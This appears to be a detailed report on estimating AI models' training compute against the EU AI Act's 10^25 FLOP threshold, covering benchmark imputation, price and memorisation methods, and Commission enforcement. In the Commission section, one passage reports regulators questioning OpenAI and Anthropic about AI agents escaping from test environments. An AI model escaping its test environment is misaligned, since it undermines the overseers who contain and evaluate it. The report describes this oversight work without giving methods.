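All five could easily train a model above the threshold, but a company's total capacity puts only a very loose upper limit on the compute used in any one training run. If OpenAI used its whole capacity for 90 days, it would perform 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 500 times the threshold. But about half of its compute in 2025 went to serving users, and the rest had to cover research, experiments and several models. A company with a million chips can also train a small model on a few hundred of them. Epoch thinks o3-mini and OpenAI's other small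 reasoning models are probably below 10^25 FLOP.

A single training run can account for only a small share of a company's compute spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. At $2 per H100-hour and the same speed as above, this would buy 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 6 to 29 times the hardware estimates for GPT-4.5.

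The capacity of a single data centre only slightly narrows the estimate of a model's training compute. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. At that rate, a training run using the whole site would pass the EU threshold in about 15 hours.

The limit is more useful for developers with few chips. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. If they ran at the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, they would need 141 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, longer than the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give for most large runs. With 8-bit numbers, they would need only 71 days. A small cluster therefore shows that a model is below the threshold only if the number format and the length of the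 run are also known and the developer didn't rent more chips elsewhere.

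## Estimates from benchmark scores, prices and speed

Outsiders often know neither a closed model's size nor the chips that trained it, but they can test the model, look up its price and measure how fast it generates text. Benchmark scores give a rough estimate of training compute, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Price and speed give a rough estimate of size, which is only one of the two numbers the 6ND rule needs.

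### From test scores to training compute

When a developer has published too little for the other methods, Epoch AI uses benchmark imputation. It works like this:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks (standard tests, such as the PhD-level science questions of GPQA), both for the model in question and for reference models with known training compute.
2. Keep only the reference models that got at least as much performance out of their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family.
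3. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the scores as a function of training compute.
4. Read each curve backwards to find the compute that matches the unknown model's score.
5. Take the median of the results across all benchmarks.

A sigmoid suits the data because scores start near the level of guessing, climb, and flatten near 100%. On the flat parts, one extra point can correspond to a huge difference in compute, so very easy and very hard tests are of little use. Epoch restricted the reference models because the models whose compute it wanted to estimate, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were probably more efficient than Llama 3. Less efficient references would have pushed the estimates up.

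To test the method, Epoch removed models with known compute from the data, refitted the curves and estimated the removed models' compute from their scores. It removed the three models in the Llama 3 family together. Epoch doesn't name them, but their true compute fits the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

| Model removed | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error | Right side of the threshold? |
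|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high | Yes |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high | No |
| Llama 3 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B, with its family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B, with its family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high | No |
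| Llama 3 405B, with its family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high | Yes |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Two models in the test had a true total between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the method put both above the threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 had the largest error but still fell below the threshold, because the model's true total was so far below it. Five of the seven estimates were too high. This may be chance in such a small test, but it is a reason to distrust imputed figures just above 10^25 FLOP.

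Most of the figures that Epoch imputed for closed models are too close to the threshold for this level of accuracy:

| Model | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | If 2.2 times too high | If 5 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 51 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | 51 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10^25 | 70 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
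| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 115 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 121 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 204 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

If the estimates were five times too high, only GPT-4.5 would still be above the threshold. There is further evidence for some of the other models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", which also suggests a total above 10^25 FLOP.

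Epoch's database lists imputed figures alongside figures calculated from parameters or chips. Epoch warns against using the imputed figures to study how scores depend on compute, because the imputation already assumes a relationship between the two. Using GPT-4o's imputed figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as a reference point for a new curve would be the same mistake.

### Algorithmic progress, and why GPT-3 can't be the reference

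GPT-3 would fail the second step of this method, even though its training compute is known far more precisely than that of most models. Developers now get far more performance out of the same compute, so a new model that matches GPT-3's scores probably took much less than 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-3 would also score close to guessing on the harder tests in use today, where the curve is flat.

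Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance. Nobody knows its rate well enough to correct for it over long periods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, based on research from 2024, while *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the range of historical estimates at 3 to 60.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

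C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b measures how good the algorithms and data are. The value of k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Llama models, and was estimated within each generation because its models share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

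The uncertainty range is 1 to 50, mostly because the three generations give very different values of k. The Llama 3.1 models alone would imply a factor of 20, which Ho and colleagues distrust but can't explain. The central estimate rises to 9 if they follow the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate, also led by Ho, of 2.83 times a year. The paper argues that many of the gains depend on the scale of training, so a rate from small models may not hold near 10^25 FLOP. A LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, calculates 16 to 60 times a year, though its author's overall estimate is about 20. The high results depend heavily on including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people think these models used a lot of compute for what they can do,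 which would make the next model to match them look like a great advance.

The table applies these rates to GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on leaked hardware figures. It shows how much compute a model with the same scores would need two years later, and how soon such a model could fall below the threshold.

| Fall in compute per year | Compute to match GPT-4 after two years (FLOP) | Time until a match needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
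|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.3 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 2.83 times | 2.6 × 10^24 | 9 months |
| 6 times | 5.8 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 20 times | 5.3 × 10^22 | 3 months |
| 60 times | 5.8 × 10^21 | 2 months |

The last row is hard to believe, because it implies that a model with a fiftieth of GPT-3's compute would have matched GPT-4 in 2025. But even at the slowest rate, a score equal to GPT-4's stops being evidence of 10^25 FLOP after about a year. Starting from GPT-3, the correction would have to cover six years. It would be a factor of about 500 at 2.83 times a year and 47,000 at 6 times a year, so choosing between these two plausible rates would change the estimate by a factor of about 90.

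The average rate of algorithmic progress can also be badly wrong for a particular model. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5, released two years later, scores 2.09. Without any algorithmic progress, reaching GPT-4.5's score would take 18 times GPT-4's compute, or 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. With two years of progress at the average rate, it would take about half of GPT-4's compute, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Hardware estimates for GPT-4.5 run from 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate that assumes no algorithmic progress is closer in this case.

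The relationship between score and model size changes faster on some tests than on others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared open models of the same size released at different times. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose by about 2 percentage points a month, while scores on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, barely changed. Better training can improve a small model's reasoning, but its size still limits how many facts it can store.

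Epoch AI didn't impute a training compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others and the result would probably have been too high. Epoch still lists it as above the threshold because it performs at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google DeepMind had plenty of chips. The first reason is weak. If the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of 2.83 a year, and Gemini 1.5 Pro took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a model released a year later could match it with 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

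### Reasoning models, distillation and video

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, which takes extra compute with every use and raises their scores without adding to their training compute. Epoch's curves come from models that mostly answer directly, so using them to estimate a reasoning model's training compute would treat the whole gain as a result of training. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini ranks above GPT-4.5, at 2.16 compared with 2.09. Yet Epoch thinks o1-mini is probably below 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 well above it.

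Epoch therefore gives no figure for reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lists them as above the threshold because it thinks their developers built them on models at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. That classification depends on the older models' compute figures, which are imputed. If GPT-4o were below the threshold, Epoch would lose most of its reason for listing o1 as above it.

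Distillation causes a similar error, because a small model that learns from a larger one's outputs can score far better than its own training compute would suggest. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation of algorithmic progress for this reason. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distils it into a student using 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the student scores like an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, imputation would put it above the threshold, although the EU doesn't count the teacher's training towards the student's total.

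It is hard to know which closed models this affects. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, thought in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. Amodei has since denied that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet involved a larger or more expensive model. There seems to be no such statement about GPT-4o.

Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch compares them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute is slightly under 10^25 FLOP. It assumes that a worse video model released within a year of Movie Gen took less compute. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 did better than Movie Gen when people chose which output they preferred, and both companies have far more chips than they would need to train a model above the threshold. Epoch therefore lists both models as above it, but marks this as speculative. It believes the other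 leading video models stayed below the threshold, based on their performance and the chips available, but it can't rule out that two of them, Kling and Seedance, exceeded it.

User preference is weak evidence of compute. The image generator Recraft V3 ranked near the top in mid-2025, although its developer probably couldn't have afforded 10^25 FLOP. A video model could also rank highly with less compute than that. For Sora and Veo 2, the conclusion is based mainly on what OpenAI and Google could afford, which only sets an upper limit on the compute used.

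### What price and speed can show about size

To write one token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory and do about two operations with each. Reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic when few people share the chips. The fastest possible output then gives a limit:

active parameters ≤ chips × memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes per parameter × tokens per second)

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read per second. Suppose a company serves a model at 100 tokens per second on eight chips that each read 4 × 10^12 bytes per second, with one byte per parameter. The model can then have at most 320 billion active parameters. This limit doubles if each parameter takes half a byte, or rises to 2.9 trillion if the company uses 72 linked chips and keeps one byte per parameter. Outsiders can measure the speed, but they rarely know the chips or the number format.

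Real systems stay below this limit because chips also lose time communicating with one another. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* accounts for this. In a mixture-of-experts model with many users, different tokens need different experts, so the chips may have to read nearly all the parameters. Some companies use a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. This makes the large model look faster, and therefore smaller, than it is.

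Price gives a second upper limit on active parameters if the company isn't selling at a loss. OpenAI's discounted price for GPT-5 was $0.625 per million input tokens. For that price, a chip that performs 10^16 FLOP/s in 4-bit format, runs at 60% utilisation and costs $8 an hour could process a million tokens through a model with about 850 billion active parameters. Informal guesses based on the price differences between GPT-5 and its smaller versions came to only 4 to 40 billion. The price is compatible with both estimates, because nobody outside OpenAI knew the profit margin.

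*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates GPT-4o's size from its price and speed. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, compared with at most 55 tokens per second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil compared these figures with a model of how fast and how cheaply H200 chips, at $3 an hour, could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4. He estimated that GPT-4o was around an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 200 billion parameters in total, and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate also relies on a leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4.

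Erdil guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated 60 tokens per second at $15 per million output tokens, had 400 billion parameters. That price and speed might also have been possible for a model as large as GPT-4, if it were sold at cost. Erdil reached the lower figure by assuming that Anthropic charges well above cost.

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of these models, so the estimates remain unchecked. The closest thing to a test uses open-weight models, whose sizes are public. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares large open-weight models and finds that neither total nor active parameters fully explain the prices. Models with similar active parameter counts can have different prices, and many companies charge close to the developer's official price. Price is therefore a poor guide to size, though OpenAI and Anthropic may set prices differently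 from companies that sell someone else's open model.

Prices from different years are even harder to compare. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A new model that costs a fifth as much as last year's may be smaller, but it may also run on cheaper chips, or its provider may face more competition.

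The assumed profit margin alone can change an estimate several times over. Another LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters and Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion. Its calculations give gross margins of 83% to 89%, meaning that running the models would cost only 11% to 17% of their price. If cost rises in proportion to active parameters, assuming no margin would make the models look six to nine times as large.

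### Estimating size from what a model remembers

Two newer methods estimate a model's size from how much it has memorised, rather than from prices or hardware. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models short fragments of 37 well-known texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and counted how often they produced the right next word. For 19 dense models, the estimates were always within a factor of two of the true size. For 16 mixture-of-experts models, the method gave lower limits that were all correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true total size.

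Li estimated models' total parameter counts from their answers to 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity, calibrating the results on 93 open models. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, but the 90% interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, and the method underestimates models that often refuse to answer. For Opus 4.8, the interval is 74 to 753 billion total parameters. This makes 650 billion *active* parameters unlikely, though Li treats the result as a lower limit because of the refusals. Reasoning also distorts this test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 17.3 points higher with its reasoning mode on, which would make it look about twelve times larger.

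Both methods measure total rather than active parameters. Nikolić's lower limit of 111 billion total parameters for GPT-4o is compatible with Erdil's figure of 200 billion. But a lower limit on total parameters isn't enough to determine whether a mixture-of-experts model is above or below the threshold.

### The missing token count

Even if the size estimates are correct, the number of training tokens is unknown. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be dense, or they may use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, as GPT-4 reportedly does. The table uses Erdil's parameter totals and covers both cases, with either all of the parameters active or about 15% of them, which is roughly the share in the GPT-4 leak.

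| Model and assumption | Active parameters | Tokens for 10^25 FLOP | Tokens for Epoch's imputed figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, dense | 200 billion | 8.3 trillion | 32 trillion |
| GPT-4o, 15% active | 30 billion | 56 trillion | 211 trillion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dense | 400 billion | 4.2 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15% active | 60 billion | 28 trillion | 100 trillion |

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dense, Epoch's figure implies 15 trillion training tokens, close to the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so the two methods are consistent. If GPT-4o has 30 billion active parameters, Epoch's figure implies 211 trillion tokens, nearly six times the largest count among the Commission's examples. Either GPT-4o has more active parameters than that, or its training compute was well below 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With 30 billion active parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens,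 pre-training GPT-4o would take 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

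## Turning the estimates into a classification

Benchmark imputation gives training compute estimates of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o. Both are above the threshold, but a typical error could put Claude 3 Opus below it and would leave GPT-4o above it. Converting each estimate into a probability of exceeding the threshold quantifies this difference.

### From an estimate to a probability

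When Epoch AI tested imputation on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2. That is enough for a rough calculation, which is an illustration and not Epoch's own. It assumes that:

- the errors are log-normal, so a result twice too high is as likely as one twice too low, and large errors are rarer than small ones;
- the method has no overall bias;
- it works as well for closed models as for the models in the test;
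- there is no other evidence about the model's compute.

Base-10 logarithms turn factors into distances, and a factor of 2.2 becomes 0.34. In a normal distribution, the average error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the standard deviation here is about 0.43. The probability that a model is above the threshold is then

Φ(log10(estimate ÷ 10^25) ÷ 0.43)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Claude 3 Opus is 0.20 above the threshold on the logarithmic scale, or 0.48 standard deviations, which gives 68%.

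| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Probability of being above 10^25 | Probability if estimates run 1.4 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10^25 | 79% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 90% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 97% | 93% |
| A model imputed at GPT-3's level | 3.14 × 10^23 | 0.02% | Under 0.01% |

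The last column drops the assumption that the method is unbiased. In Epoch's seven published test results, the estimates were on average 1.4 times the true values (geometric mean), though this may be due to chance. With a bias of that size, the probability that Claude 3 Opus exceeds the threshold would be only slightly above 50%.

The assumed spread of errors may also be slightly too wide. It implies that one error in twenty is larger than a factor of 6.9, whereas Epoch's 90% interval ends at a factor of 5.0. A narrower curve that matches Epoch's interval would raise the figures for Claude 3 Opus to 72% and GPT-4o to 95%.

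Other evidence can matter more than either correction. Epoch describes Claude 3 Opus as "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4", and GPT-4's estimated training compute is about twice the threshold. If that is right, the 68% probability that Claude 3 Opus exceeds the threshold is too low.

A probability of 68% or 76% also means that some models with such estimates will be below the threshold. Among the test models, the formula would have given Qwen-2.5 72B a 66% chance of being above it and Llama 3 70B a 76% chance, but both are below.

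The seven imputed models' probabilities of being above the threshold add up to 5.8, so we should expect about one of the seven to be below it. If the errors in the estimates were independent, the chance that all seven models are above the threshold would be only 26%. But the errors are probably related, because the same curves produced all seven estimates. If the curves run too high, several models could be wrongly classified as above the threshold at once.

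To be 95% sure that a model is above the threshold, an imputed estimate would have to reach about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 162 times GPT-3's compute. Estimates from more precise methods can be closer to the threshold. For models with good disclosure, estimates based on chips and estimates based on parameters differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If that were the typical error, an estimate of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough for 95% confidence.

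A model at GPT-3's level is much easier to classify. Epoch AI grades the records in its database as accurate within a factor of 3 ("Confident"), 10 ("Likely") or 30 ("Speculative"). Even if an estimate of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP were 30 times too low, the true total would be 9.4 × 10^24, still just below the threshold. The realistic error for GPT-3 itself is about 5%.

Developers of small models can sometimes rule out the threshold without a precise figure. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, estimates that the larger one took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1.5 times GPT-3's compute. Even at 100% utilisation, the chips could have performed at most 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP in the hours used, a fourteenth of the threshold. However, the report's subtitle includes the phrase "continual learning of frontier models", which suggests that the developer started from existing weights. If so, these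 figures leave out the compute used to produce those weights, which also matters and could be far larger than the developer's own.

### Epoch AI's list

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had judged that 33 models were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It graded the estimates by precision and named another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

| Epoch's judgement | Number of models | Examples |
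|---|---|---|
| Above, high-precision estimate | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 3, Pangu Ultra |
| Above, low-precision estimate | 14 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o |
| Above, speculative | 10 | Claude Opus 4, o1, Veo 3 |
| Probably below, not ruled out | 22 | Kling, Seedance |

These grades describe how precise an estimate is, not how likely a model is to be above the threshold. Huawei's Pangu Ultra has a high-precision estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would fall below the threshold if the true figure were 10% lower. Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, but its classification is safer because Epoch's likely range starts at 5 × 10^25, five times the threshold. Six of the 33 estimates are no more than 20% above the threshold, and eight models have no compute figure.

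For some of the 22 uncertain models, Epoch had an estimate whose range included the threshold. For others, it had too little information to make an estimate but suspected a large training run because the model ranked well and its developer had plenty of chips.

The list could also be missing some models. Epoch searched recent releases from companies with enough hardware, benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On the leaderboards, it looked for models that did at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above the threshold. It could have missed a model that used a lot of compute but scored badly, or one that its developer never announced.

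The page still showed 33 models on 24 November 2026, none from that year. The count therefore reflects mid-2025, and the true number is certainly higher now.

### How many models to expect

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Only two of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list have estimates above 10^26. Adding the other 31 to the central projection gives roughly 60 models above the EU threshold, even if nobody trained another model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

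*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Going from 33 models to 165 in three and a half years takes growth of about 58% a year, which would give about 66 models at the end of 2026. That is close to the figure implied by Epoch's projection, though neither number is a count of actual models.

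Such forecasts are very imprecise. The study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's research centre projected between 25 and 2,007 models across three dates from August 2025 to August 2026. The high end looks far too high for August 2026, but Epoch's count of 33 had already passed the low end.

The number of models subject to legal duties will differ from all of these figures, because the Act applies to models on the EU market and some large models may never go on sale there. The number also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 came from further training of V3, but it warns that some policy frameworks might count each released version separately.

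More models also mean more work for the AI Office. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team. Epoch's list has slightly fewer than one model per safety employee, but at Kumar and Manning's median there would be more than four. The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

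### What the Commission has disclosed

Official information could settle cases that outside estimates leave open, but very little of it is public. The Commission does not publish the notifications it receives. It does have to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but news coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't mention one, though a list may exist somewhere less visible.

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received them and that the Commission would not name the companies. According to Mondaq, the Commission asked these companies about copyright and training data, and they had neither published the required summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The copyright and training-data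 duties apply to general-purpose models of any size, so the figure is not a count of companies with models above the threshold.

A separate set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. The Commission didn't say who received these either, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

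ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that by 9 November the companies had answered and the AI Office was analysing their replies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had just sent both companies further questions about how many incidents involved their AI agents escaping from test environments, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. She said that the companies are obliged to report such incidents and had done so, although the Commission had learned of some from the press.

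This is indirect evidence about classification, because the Act requires incident reports only for models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore seems to place at least one model from each company in that class. Virkkunen's reported remarks do not specify the models or their training compute.

The Commission could ask about compute in the same way. According to Mondaq, incorrect or misleading answers can lead to fines, and the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough.

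People outside the Commission can also send it evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowing, and that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting. An employee with access to the training records could provide far better evidence than any outside estimate.

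### Exceptions on both sides of the threshold

Even an accurate compute figure doesn't always settle a model's classification, because the provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. To do so, it must submit substantiated arguments with its notification, based on the model's specific characteristics. If the Commission finds them insufficient, it must reject them, and the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

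Older models such as GPT-4, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, are natural candidates for this exception. Erben and colleagues expected the current threshold to capture previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. But the Act says a provider may "exceptionally" show that its model poses no such risk. If dozens of ageing models qualified, changing the threshold would be simpler than deciding each case.

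The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which go beyond compute. According to a Commission FAQ, a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". Under Article 52, only providers of designated models can request a reassessment, and they must wait at least six months and give new reasons.

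*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model that generates proteins. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly three times GPT-3's compute and a tenth of the threshold. No reasonable correction to this estimate would put it above 10^25, so the paper bases its argument on other properties, including the model's unusual inputs and outputs.

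That may be difficult to argue, because ESM3 would first have to count as general-purpose. It easily passes the compute part of the Commission's indicative test, but it outputs proteins rather than language, images or video. Still, the example shows why an outsider can more safely conclude "below 10^25 FLOP" than "not a systemic-risk model".

### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

Some researchers doubt that compute should determine how a model is classified. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) that she had identified real problems but misjudged the purpose of the thresholds.

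In their view, a compute threshold should be an initial filter that identifies which models regulators should examine more closely and makes companies invest in understanding the risks. More precise tests, such as evaluations of a model's capabilities, should then determine which safety measures the model needs.

Heim and Koessler's main argument for a compute threshold is that a company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, whereas capability tests need a trained model and the number of users is unknown until after release. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold mostly spares small companies. They accept that estimates of risk or capability would be better proxies, but these are much harder to get early on.

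Hooker's objection has become stronger in some respects since then. Algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With such improvements, a model pre-trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^25 or more, while its total compute stayed well below the threshold.

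Compute used when people run a model doesn't count either. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the EU threshold with the 10^26 threshold in a since-revoked US executive order and finds that neither imposes any duty based on that compute. This exclusion matters most for reasoning models.

Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any single one. The risks that worry regulators, such as cyberattacks, can depend on a few specific skills, so compute may not reliably predict those risks either.

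Compute can still serve as a filter, which only has to be useful and early, but these limitations make the exceptions more important. The Commission has to notice and designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold, and providers of harmless models above it need a realistic chance of rebutting the presumption. Heim and Koessler say that precautionary measures based on compute should be removable if they turn out to be unnecessary, which is roughly what the rebuttal allows.

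They say one advantage of compute is that outside parties can verify it, including the cloud companies that rent out the chips. Those companies may be able to check a developer's total, but the public usually can't, as the large errors in estimates for closed models show.

### Aiming for the top 10 to 20 models

Erben, Heim and colleagues suggest using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than all models that reach a fixed level of capability. This is their recommendation, not the Commission's position. They propose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to do this for now, with a review twice a year.

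In Epoch AI's central projection, a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would soon fall outside that range. The cumulative number of notable models above it would grow from about 10 at the start of 2026 to about 30 a year later, and to more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. The largest on Epoch's mid-2025 list is Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 146 times GPT-3's compute. Six models on the list have estimates at or above that level, and up to eight more without estimates could also reach it. The total would be between 6 and 14, which is fairly close to the target.

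A moving threshold has its own drawbacks. Developers would find it harder to plan, because a competitor's training run could change their obligations. Erben and colleagues also worry that leading companies might time or shape their disclosures to influence the threshold. A moving threshold would also not properly account for algorithmic progress, since a more efficient model could match the leading models with much less than a tenth of their compute.

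It would also make outside estimates less reliable. An outsider needs only a model's own compute to compare it with a fixed threshold, but a threshold tied to the largest training run would shift for every model if the estimate for that run were wrong. If Grok 3's true figure were half of Epoch's estimate, for instance, the threshold would fall to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would move above it.
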